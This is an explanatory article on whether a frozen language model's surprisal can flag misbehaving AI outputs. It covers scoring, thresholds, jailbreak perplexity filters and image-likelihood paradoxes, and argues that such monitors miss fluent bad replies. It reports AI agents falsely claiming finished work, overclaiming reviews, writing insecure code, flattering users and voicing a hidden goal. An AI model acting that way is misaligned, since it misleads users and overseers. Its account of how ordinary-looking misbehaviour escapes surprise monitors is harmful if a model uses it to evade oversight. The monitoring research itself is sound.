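# Detecting misbehaving AI outputs by the surprise of a frozen pretrained model

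## The proposal and how a frozen model scores an output

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can compute how probable any piece of text is. Developers mostly use this ability to generate text, but they can also use it to check text that another system wrote. Some researchers have proposed such checks as a safety measure, on the theory that a very improbable output may be a sign that something has gone wrong.

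Suppose a user asks an assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The assistant calls the to-do software, which returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the task is on the list. Before the reply is sent, a second language model, which has not been updated since its training ended and takes no part in the conversation, scores how improbable the reply is given what came before. If the score exceeds a set limit, the reply goes to a human reviewer. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use the failed function call as an example in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, and they want checks of this general kind to run alongside existing safety filters. The score might not be high in this example, because "The task has been added" is a very ordinary sentence for an assistant to write.

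Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and developers adjust its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any training to act as an assistant. A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters stay fixed while it scores another system's outputs. "World model" is a broader term for a model that predicts what comes next in text, video or sensor data, and it includes pretrained language models. A misbehaving output is a reply or action that is unsafe or deceptive, or that games its task, whether or not it looks unusual.

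### From probabilities to a score

Suppose the reply is "Your task was added" and each word is one token. The frozen model processes the reply from left to right. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score uses only the probability of the token that actually appears.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| task | 0.25 | 2 bits |
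| was | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| added | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The probability of the whole reply is the product of the four, which is 1/128. Products of this sort become unmanageably small for longer texts, so researchers take logarithms and add. The log-likelihood of a reply is the logarithm of its probability. Its surprisal is the same number with the sign reversed:

surprisal = −log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

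Here that comes to 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, or about 3.4. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

"Surprise" here means surprisal, a quantity from information theory that is zero for an event that is certain. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) illustrates it with a sentence about the capital of France that ends in "Tokyo", and adds that the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

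If the last token were instead "deleted", and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,024, that token alone would carry 10 bits. The total would rise to 16 bits, the average to 4 and the perplexity to 16, which would exceed any sensible limit. But in a 100-token reply whose other 99 tokens average 1.75 bits, the same 10-bit token raises the perplexity only from about 3.4 to about 3.6. Using the total instead of the average doesn't solve this, because totals grow with length and long replies would look suspicious merely for being long. Most people who build such detectors choose the average.

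The frozen model can score just the reply, given the user's message, or the whole conversation. Feng and colleagues score the whole conversation, after further training their scoring model on conversations already labelled safe. Its scores therefore measure distance from approved assistant behaviour, rather than from text in general as a raw base model's would.

The arithmetic is similar for images and sensor readings, except that models of such data often give a probability density rather than a probability. A density must be integrated over a region to give a probability, as *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains. Researchers still call the logarithm of the density a log-likelihood. For images, they usually divide the surprisal by the number of values in the image and report bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

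Even a perfect model would find harmless text somewhat surprising. Write p* for the distribution that the training data really come from and p for the model's distribution. Then

average surprisal = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

where H(p*) is the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability built into them, and the KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions, taken over samples from p*. Training can shrink only the second term. Good replies therefore have a spread of scores well above zero, and somebody has to decide where in that spread, or beyond it, suspicion begins.

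### Setting the limit

Feng and colleagues make that decision with a threshold, which they set by scoring a collection of safe conversations and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 safe conversations, the threshold would fall between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The user picks the fraction of good runs that the monitor may flag, and that fraction determines the threshold.

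A detector's false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags, and its recall is the share of bad outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. The 1% false positive rate holds only for conversations similar to the ones used to set the threshold. If users write in a new language or make a new kind of request, the rate can be much higher.

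Many papers instead report a single number called AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random bad item higher than a random good one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can be high even when the detector catches few bad items at a low false positive rate. For example, a detector that scores every bad reply above 90% of the good ones and below the other 10% has an AUROC of 0.9, but it catches no bad replies at a false positive rate of 1%.

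### Why the idea attracts people

The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier that developers train on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. For rare or new kinds of misbehaviour, there may be hardly any examples to train on. Engineers who monitor critical machinery have long had the same problem, because they have many records of normal operation but few of breakdowns. *A review of novelty detection* describes their standard solution, which is to model only the normal data and treat whatever departs from it as suspect. A surprise score works the same way, so developers need good outputs to set the threshold but don't need labelled misbehaviour.

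The larger hope is to catch failures that nobody foresaw. In the to-do list case, Feng and colleagues suppose a guard model whose training data contained only successful function calls, all labelled safe. The guard model has in effect learned to treat function calls as safe, so it passes the false report. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector detects data from a different source than the data it was fitted to. It would detect that a conversation with a failed call is unlike the others, without judging whether it is safe. Feng and colleagues would flag a conversation if it fails either check. They accept that many anomalies are harmless, but reply that developers can add these to the detector's training data so that they no longer count as anomalies.

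This is a reasonable answer for a developer with staff to review the flags. It weakens the claim that the method needs no labels, since deciding which anomalies are harmless is a form of labelling. But this labelling takes less work than gathering examples of a failure that has not happened yet.

Developers retrain assistants often, and an assistant's habits can shift a little with every round. If developers kept refitting the scoring model to the assistant's latest outputs, it would shift too, and a gradual slide into flattery, for example, might never score as unusual. A frozen model gives the same text the same score next year as today. The drawback is that it will assign low probability to even harmless mentions of product names, events and slang from after its training ended.

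The check is cheap as well, because scoring a text takes one pass through a model that may be far smaller than the assistant.

### From oil pipelines to chatbots

The idea is much older than chatbots. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) responded to a complaint from industrial users that it was difficult to show a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use. One source of error was input that differed significantly from the training data. Bishop proposed a way to quantify that novelty and demonstrated it on a network for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Bishop had presented an earlier version at a conference in September 1993.

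Later researchers drew a simple method from this, which Nalisnick and colleagues credit to Bishop among others. It fits a density model to a classifier's training inputs, then declines to classify any new input whose density is below some limit, because the classifier probably saw too few examples in that region to be trusted. The method was still current at a research panel in 2017. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested its central premise on modern image models and got such poor results that they advised against using these densities to recognise familiar data until researchers understood them better.

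Bishop's check was applied to a network's inputs, where an unfamiliar input is a reason to doubt the network's answer, whatever the answer is. The present proposals apply the check to what an AI system says or does. This is a more demanding use of the score, because an unfamiliar output is supposed to be evidence that the output itself is bad.

The step is fairly natural in robotics. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) compare a world model's predictions with what a controlled machine does, and trigger a measure such as an emergency stop when the error passes a threshold. For language models, Feng and colleagues made the most direct case and built the MOOD benchmark to test it.

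Related work looks for anomalies inside the model being monitored. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the research group ARC imagines a system that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The picture may be the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has tampered with the cameras, so ARC wants to detect when the prediction came about for an unusual reason, which no score computed from the picture alone could do. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried detectors based on internal features. Some did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The agent monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also belongs to this line of work, since it measures distances between internal activations and computes no likelihoods.

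### Whether anyone relies on it

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software uses perplexity to check users' prompts, rather than a model's outputs, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get an assistant around its safety training. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents two rules, both of which compute perplexity with GPT-2 large, an old and small language model by current standards. One rule measures the beginning and end of a prompt and flags very high perplexity, because some automated attacks attach near-gibberish there. It catches 49 of 50 such attacks with a false positive rate of 0.04%, but the 49 catches follow from the choice of threshold, which NVIDIA set at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks.

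The second rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it flags prompts that are long and unsurprising. High perplexity therefore makes a prompt less likely to be flagged under this rule, but more likely under the product's first rule. At the default setting, the second rule catches 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.44% of other prompts. NVIDIA also warns of significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

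OpenAI's monitoring includes activation probes (small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Neither lists a surprise score. To find failures that nobody anticipated, Sheahan (2026), in OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to detect misbehaviour from the way users respond to it. OpenAI could still use a likelihood score within a monitoring layer, as could another laboratory, but OpenAI does not present one as something it depends on.

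### What would have to be true

The case for surprise as a detector of misbehaviour rests on four assumptions.

1. Misbehaving outputs are improbable under the frozen model. This is a claim about where bad outputs fall, and it depends on what the model learned from. Text from the web contains plenty of lies, threats and flattery.

2. The model's likelihood reveals what is unfamiliar to it. Without this, the first assumption would need checking separately for each kind of failure, with labelled examples, and the hope of catching unforeseen ones would have nothing under it. Nalisnick and colleagues found image models that gave unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood than their own training data.

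3. The gap between good and bad outputs is wide enough at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, of which 100 are bad. A detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate finds 50 of them and flags about 10,000 good replies as well, so a reviewer has to go through some 200 flags for each bad reply.

4. The gap survives when the watched system is optimised. Developers may train the assistant against the score, or have it draft many replies and send the least surprising one. Either would favour misbehaviour in ordinary-looking words, even if nobody intended it.

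## Improbable, unfamiliar and harmful are different properties

Assumption 1 is that misbehaving outputs are improbable under the frozen model. "Improbable", "unlike anything in the training data" and "bad" often describe different replies, and the assumption is appealing partly because they sound like descriptions of the same ones.

An output is improbable if the frozen model gives it a low probability, for whatever reason. It is unfamiliar if the model's training data contained little or nothing like it. "Harmful" here means misbehaving, and whether an output is harmful often depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a file was really saved.

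Suppose a user asks for a random password of 12 letters and digits. Any particular password has about 71 bits of surprisal, because each of the 62 possible characters is equally likely at each position. Yet passwords are familiar, and this one is harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes anomalies from out-of-distribution data, since an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution.

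Familiar statements are not necessarily true either. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines familiarity as the likelihood that related claims or entities appeared in a model's pretraining data. Its unfamiliar statements use invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Its dataset also includes the false statement that vancomycin, an antibiotic, is not indicated for lower respiratory tract infections. This statement uses ordinary medical vocabulary, but a doctor who believed it could do much more harm than one who believed the statement about Norminsk.

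### Harmful outputs that are probable

Real agents have made many false reports like the "task added" message in the to-do list example. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done", a very predictable message. But the pull request that the user wanted updated was following a different branch, so the work never reached it.

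Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common such reports are. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, and used the agents' tool calls to check which files they had opened. The test was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review and another 27.5% left the gap unmentioned. That makes 622 misleading reports in 1,140 runs. A model that had learned exactly how these agents report would therefore assign more total probability to misleading reports than to accurate ones. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

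Insecure code is also common. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six frontier agents 450 programming tasks built from real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best agent produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. For every agent, at least about two thirds of the working solutions had a security hole. Wu and colleagues chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the share may be lower in everyday programming. But *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed applications it examined, all written largely by AI from plain-language requests.

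Flattery is a milder case of harmful output that isn't improbable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that leading models endorsed the problematic actions described to them 47% of the time on average. If a scoring model assigned endorsement that same probability, an endorsement would carry about 1.1 bits of surprise, slightly more than the 1 bit of a coin toss.

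### Harmless outputs that are improbable

Most of a mathematical proof is routine and easy to predict, but a model trained on older proofs will tend to assign low probability to the step that introduces a new idea. A faulty proof of the same theorem could follow a textbook pattern up to a subtle mistake and be less surprising than the correct one.

A correct reply in Faroese, which has little text on the web, will probably score more bits per token than the same reply in English. Programming languages differ too. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked them by the perplexity that 18 models gave to code. Java, Go, C# and PHP had the lowest perplexity, while Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C had the highest. If the same surprise limit applies to every language, a harmless shell script is therefore more likely to be sent to a reviewer than a Java program with a security hole.

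A developer could set a separate limit for each language. This would help if there are enough safe examples in each, but it only accounts for the kinds of variation that somebody anticipated.

### What pretraining text teaches about misbehaviour

Pretraining text includes phishing emails, forged reviews, propaganda and transcripts of fraud trials. A base model that gave low probability to the next line of a phishing email would predict that text less accurately.

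Falsehood as such need not be improbable either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the main experiment, the largest model had 86 million parameters. When a single consistent false rule produced the wrong answers, this model gave the correct answer 48.8% of the probability that the two shared. This is roughly what copying the frequencies in the data would give. When the errors were random, the correct answer held 59.0% against all the possible errors together. (One false rule of a different design did worse than the others, leaving 55.6% for the correct answer.)

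Random errors are also individually improbable, because there were about a dozen ways to get each problem wrong, and these split the probability left over from the correct answer. Surprise should therefore detect haphazard mistakes better than consistent ones. This is a weakness in a safety check, since a deceptive reply is more likely to be a consistent story than a random slip.

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI systems that turn on their makers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained language model to an author who can write many characters, including fictional AIs. In one example, a user asks Claude Opus 4 what makes it different from other assistants, and the researchers begin its reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continues with "making paperclips", a stock goal of rogue machines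 in discussions of AI risk. Claude Opus 4 is a trained assistant rather than a base model, but Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that its assistant training encouraged this goal. They think it came from AI characters in the pretraining text. A sinister continuation was likely in that context, so a surprise score would not have flagged it.

### Which probability to score

A phrase like "the probability of the reply" can mean at least three things:

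- p(reply), the probability of the words on their own;
- p(reply | conversation), their probability after everything said and done so far;
- p(reply | conversation, good assistant), their probability if, in addition, the assistant is known to behave well.

In the to-do list example, "The task has been added" might carry 13 bits of surprise on its own and the honest "The request returned an error" 20 bits, because the second sentence is rarer (all figures here are invented). Scoring p(reply) would then make the honest report look worse. Once the model has the whole conversation, including the error message, the figures might be 3 bits for the false report and 2 for the honest one, which are too close to be useful. If the model also has good reason to predict an honest assistant, they might be 10 bits and 1 bit. The false report stands out only in this last case, although the wording of both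 replies is the same throughout.

The surprisal of an output can depend heavily on its context. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) measured the surprisal of identical pieces of insecure code after an ordinary programming request and after a request that said the vulnerabilities were wanted for legitimate purposes, such as testing a security scanner. Over the first 64 tokens, the patterns of surprisal were similar among replies to the same kind of request, but unrelated or opposed between the two kinds. Giordani cautions that structural differences between the two datasets could also produce such an effect.

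Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, placed the same reply after two different system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), one describing a dangerously reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The model's internal activations on the reply's tokens differed in a consistent way between the two. Nadaf measured activations rather than surprisal, so this is indirect evidence about surprisal scores.

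### The mixture argument

Even with the right context, there is a more basic difficulty. Suppose that the model's prediction for the next reply is a blend: 99% of it is what a well-behaved assistant would write and 1% is what a misbehaving one would write. For a particular reply, let g be its probability under good behaviour and b its probability under bad behaviour. Then

p(reply) = 0.99 g + 0.01 b

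and, by Bayes' rule,

chance that the reply is bad = 0.01 b / (0.99 g + 0.01 b)

where "bad" means that the reply came from the misbehaving part of the blend. Now compare two replies.

| Reply | g | b | p(reply) | Surprisal | Chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 29.8 bits | 0.91 |
| B | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 39.9 bits | 0.01 |

Reply B is about 10 bits more surprising than reply A, but A is almost certainly the bad one. A limit of 35 bits would flag B and pass A, and any limit low enough to flag A would also flag B. Averaging over tokens doesn't help, because A and B can have the same length.

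Writing the chance as odds makes the reason plain:

odds that the reply is bad = (0.01 / 0.99) × (b / g)

The ratio b/g is 1,000 for A and 1 for B. Total surprise does not appear in the formula. If g and b for reply B both fell by a factor of a million, the reply would be 20 bits more surprising, but its chance of being bad would still be 1%.

Surprise would rank replies correctly if misbehaviour were spread evenly over all possible replies, because b would then be the same for each of them and the least probable replies would have the highest b/g. That assumption may fit a broken sensor, whose readings could be almost anything, but it is a poor fit for a misbehaving assistant, which writes fluent, plausible sentences much as a good one does.

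Li and colleagues make the same point about OOD detection in general. The chance that a data point comes from another source depends on its probability under that source divided by its overall probability, and in general you can't infer this ratio from the denominator alone. In their simplest example, the normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the normal data assigns equal surprise to −3 and 3, although only 3 is likely to come from the other source. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a very poor description of the data but a better detector, because it then assigns the most surprise to high values. The AUROC is about 0.86 for the accurate model and approaches 0.92 for the shifted one.

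Theoretical work on alignment often divides a language model's distribution into good and bad parts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) do this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by grouping the sources of the training text, some toxic and others polite. A prompt changes the weights of the two parts, possibly by a lot. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the two parts are different enough and the bad part has any weight, some prompt will make the model behave like the bad part.

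That theorem is about the model that writes the replies, but the reweighting happens in a scoring model too, so misbehaviour becomes less surprising as it continues. Once reply A is part of the conversation, the bad part's weight has risen from 1% to 91%. If the same author then writes another reply with the same g and b, that reply has a surprise of 23.4 bits instead of 29.8.

Ordinary text shows a hint of the same effect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event as true or false. About 2.1% of mentions were certainly false, and a mention was roughly twice as likely to be false if another mention in the same article was. The parallel is loose because the labels record whether an event took place rather than whether a writer lied.

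A jailbreak that persuades an assistant to play a villain also makes villainous replies more probable under any frozen model that scores them in context, so they are harder to detect by surprise. A developer could hide the user's message from the scoring model, but this would also remove context that reveals other failures, such as a false report of success after an error message.

### Log-probabilities before and after narrow fine-tuning

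Researchers have measured some of these probabilities while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. This gives them related models, some that behave well and some that behave badly, and they can measure the probability each assigns to the same text.

Giordani compared the probabilities that three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model gave to one harmful reply, in which an assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The versions were the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the "instruct" version trained to act as an assistant, and a misaligned version made by further training the instruct model on insecure code. The instruct model gave the reply a much lower probability than the other two did, so it would have been a fairly good monitor on this example. The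 base model would have been a poor one, because its probabilities were very close to the misaligned model's.

The result did not carry over to larger collections. Giordani took 400 fixed answers from each of nine published datasets and had each model score all of them. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole answer, so numbers closer to zero mean more probable answers.

| Dataset | Kind of answer | Base | Instruct | Misaligned |
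|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | aligned | −58 | −91 | −39 |
| TruthfulQA | aligned | −43 | −77 | −34 |
| Alpaca | aligned | −95 | −124 | −82 |
| Alpaca Reward | aligned | −137 | −184 | −124 |
| Insecure Code | misaligned | −50 | −105 | −18 |
| Toxic | misaligned | −171 | −235 | −165 |
| Anthropic HHRF | misaligned | −404 | −557 | −376 |
| Toxic QA | misaligned | −627 | −712 | −636 |
| Implicit Toxic | misaligned | −115 | −187 | −101 |

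Because the numbers are totals and long answers score lower, comparisons are safe along a row but not down a column. The instruct model gave all nine sets, including the good answers, a lower probability than the base model did. Its surprisal was 30% to 80% higher on the aligned sets (50% on average) and 14% to 112% higher on the misaligned sets (53% on average). Giordani reports no significant difference between the two groups.

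The most encouraging result for the proposal is on insecure code, where the instruct model's surprisal was more than double the base model's. But the second-largest increase was on the truthful answers in TruthfulQA. This is probably because assistant training narrows a model's predictions to its own phrasing, so any other phrasing becomes surprising. Giordani's entropy figures fit this explanation, since the instruct model's next-token predictions were more concentrated than the base model's on every dataset.

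Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, avoided much of the phrasing problem by comparing aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompt, both written by a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Four models scored the pairs: the original instruct model, the medical version, and versions fine-tuned on risky financial advice and on dangerous sports recommendations. Each pair's score was the misaligned answer's average log-probability per token minus the aligned answer's.

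Fine-tuning raised this margin by 0.41 to 0.47 on the 50 main pairs and by about 0.29 on ten validation pairs. The original model therefore gave the misaligned answers less probability, relative to the aligned ones, than the misbehaving fine-tuned models did, as the proposal requires. A control model fine-tuned on benign medical advice had a margin of −0.15 on the validation pairs, so it gave the aligned answers somewhat more probability.

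Averages of this size are small compared with the differences between prompts. On nine further prompts, the medical version's margin ranged from −0.33 to 0.62. The average margin on these prompts was within about 0.02 of zero for all three misbehaving models, although they gave misaligned answers to the same prompts 39% to 51% of the time. The samples are small, and the medical version wrote all the scored answers, which may favour its own habits.

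Nadaf used a similar margin with a 14-billion-parameter instruct model and found that training on insecure code raised the relative probability of misaligned answers. Training on the same code presented as teaching material also raised it.

### Scoring against good behaviour

A defender of the proposal can accept most of this and reply that a raw base model is the wrong scorer. Misbehaviour only needs to be improbable for a good assistant, and developers can build a model that predicts what such an assistant would say. The simplest way is to prompt the base model. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that helpful replies became the most probable continuation. Feng and colleagues go further and fit the scoring model to safe conversations.

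The strongest evidence that this can work comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Each model had to predict which of two actions an AI assistant would take, one aligned and the other misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no such documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

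If we read these rates as probabilities, the surprisal of the misaligned choice rose from 1.2 bits to 3.5. So choosing what the frozen model learns from can make the assumption truer. But 3.5 bits is small in a long reply. The earlier example, a 100-token reply averaging 1.75 bits per token, totals 175 bits, and ordinary differences in wording could easily hide the increase.

The mixture argument also limits how far this can go. A perfect model of good behaviour would score replies by g alone. Reply A would then score 33.2 bits and reply B 39.9, so the harmless reply would still look worse, though by less than before. The order reverses only when a good assistant would almost never write the bad reply. If g for reply A were 10⁻²⁰, for example, it would score 66 bits, well above reply B. Threats and open sabotage may be this improbable, but "Done" is not, unless the model takes proper account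 of the error message a few lines earlier. Estimating b/g directly would deal with reply B, but it requires a second model for comparison.

Fitting a model to good behaviour also requires examples of good behaviour. Even if every example were good, some errors would remain probable under the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses base models trained only on valid dialogues, concludes that they still produce errors, and expects higher error rates when the training dialogues are less ideal. Real collections of examples are far from perfect. If a developer had collected the final reports from Smyth and colleagues' file reviews and kept every one that looked professional, more than half of those kept could have been misleading. To identify the misleading ones, the developer would have had to check each report against the record of what the agent had opened.

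## Unfamiliar data that models find more likely than their training data

Assumption 2 is that the likelihood a model assigns to data reveals whether the data is unfamiliar to it. Images are convenient for testing this, because researchers can train a model on one collection of pictures, freeze it, and score another collection that obviously shows something else. It is often hard to say what is unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the web.

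Nalisnick and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on three kinds of generative model. The model they studied most closely, Glow, is a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into random-looking noise through a series of reversible steps, then computes the image's density from that noise and from how much the steps stretch the space around the image. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code, rebuilds the image from it, and gives only an approximate likelihood.

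### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. The table shows average bits per dimension under two Glow models, one trained only on CIFAR-10 and the other only on FashionMNIST. Lower numbers mean more likely images.

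| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | plain grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
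| FashionMNIST | plain black image | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | random noise | 8.686 |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image, the house numbers being more likely. For clothing and digits, with 784 values per image, the gap is about 880 bits.

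A monitor that flagged surprising images would easily catch random noise, but it would miss the images of house numbers and rate a blank grey square as far more normal than the model's training photographs.

A few odd images can't explain these averages, because nearly the whole range of scores for house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihoods. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 a modestly higher one. PixelCNN and the VAE had the same problem on both pairs in the table. The PixelCNN result is the most worrying for language models, because PixelCNN and language models both compute likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of successive predictions.

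The failure appears when a model trained on varied data scores simpler data. In the opposite direction, models ranked the data as they should. A Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a Glow trained on digits gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. This is unfortunate for the proposal, since a base model is trained on extremely varied text and most of what it would monitor is simpler.

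Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped, because house numbers scored higher throughout. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different random starting points gave almost the same result. They also examined the two parts of a flow's density separately. The noise part ranked the two collections mostly as expected, with house numbers slightly less likely, but the stretching part outweighed this difference. So they built a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image, but house numbers still scored higher.

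### Data that sit inside the training data

To find out why, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood near a central image x₀. Write p for the model's density, p* for the source of the training data and q for the source of the unfamiliar data. Then

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g·(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀)

where g is the slope of log p at x₀ and C is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply log p curves there. Now average this over the unfamiliar data, average it over the training data, and subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels. If both collections have x₀ as their mean, the slope term averages to zero as well, which leaves

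E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two collections and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. When this is positive, the unfamiliar data are more likely on average.

Around a peak, log p curves downwards, so C is negative. If the unfamiliar data vary less than the training data, the difference in covariances is also negative, so the product of the two is positive. Data that cluster closely around the middle of the training data therefore get a higher likelihood than the training data, which are spread farther from the peak.

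For example, suppose a one-dimensional model has learned a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the unfamiliar data follow a bell curve with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then C is −1 and the variances are 1 and 0.25, so the unfamiliar data score higher by ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 in natural logarithms, or 0.54 bits. For an image with 3,072 independent values of this kind, the difference would be about 1,660 bits.

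The same formula explains the direction of the effect. If the model has instead learned the narrow curve, C is −4, and the wider data score lower by 1.5 nats, or 2.2 bits, per value.

SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, fits this description fairly well, and Nalisnick and colleagues say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They summed the variance over all pixel positions in each of the three colour channels and got 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The two datasets' average images are also roughly alike, although they differ at some positions by nearly 38 levels on a scale of 256. In the version of Glow with constant stretching, each channel's difference in variance is multiplied by a square, which can't be negative. The formula therefore predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever parameters the model has learned, which would explain why five models did no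 better than one.

They tested this by fading images towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance and leaves the subject recognisable. Likelihood rose for both collections.

This account is still rough because the approximation holds only near x₀ and the result about signs applies only to one kind of flow.

### Entropy and average surprisal

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the earlier formula for average surprisal, an exact identity that holds for data from any source q and not just for the training data. In terms of log-likelihood, it is

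E_q[log p] = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) is the same whichever model does the scoring. Unfamiliar data will score better than the training data whenever

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p) < H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

and this can happen with a large KL(q ‖ p), as long as H(q) is low enough. A source that always produces the same grey square has no entropy at all, so its entire 0.589 bits per dimension is divergence from the model.

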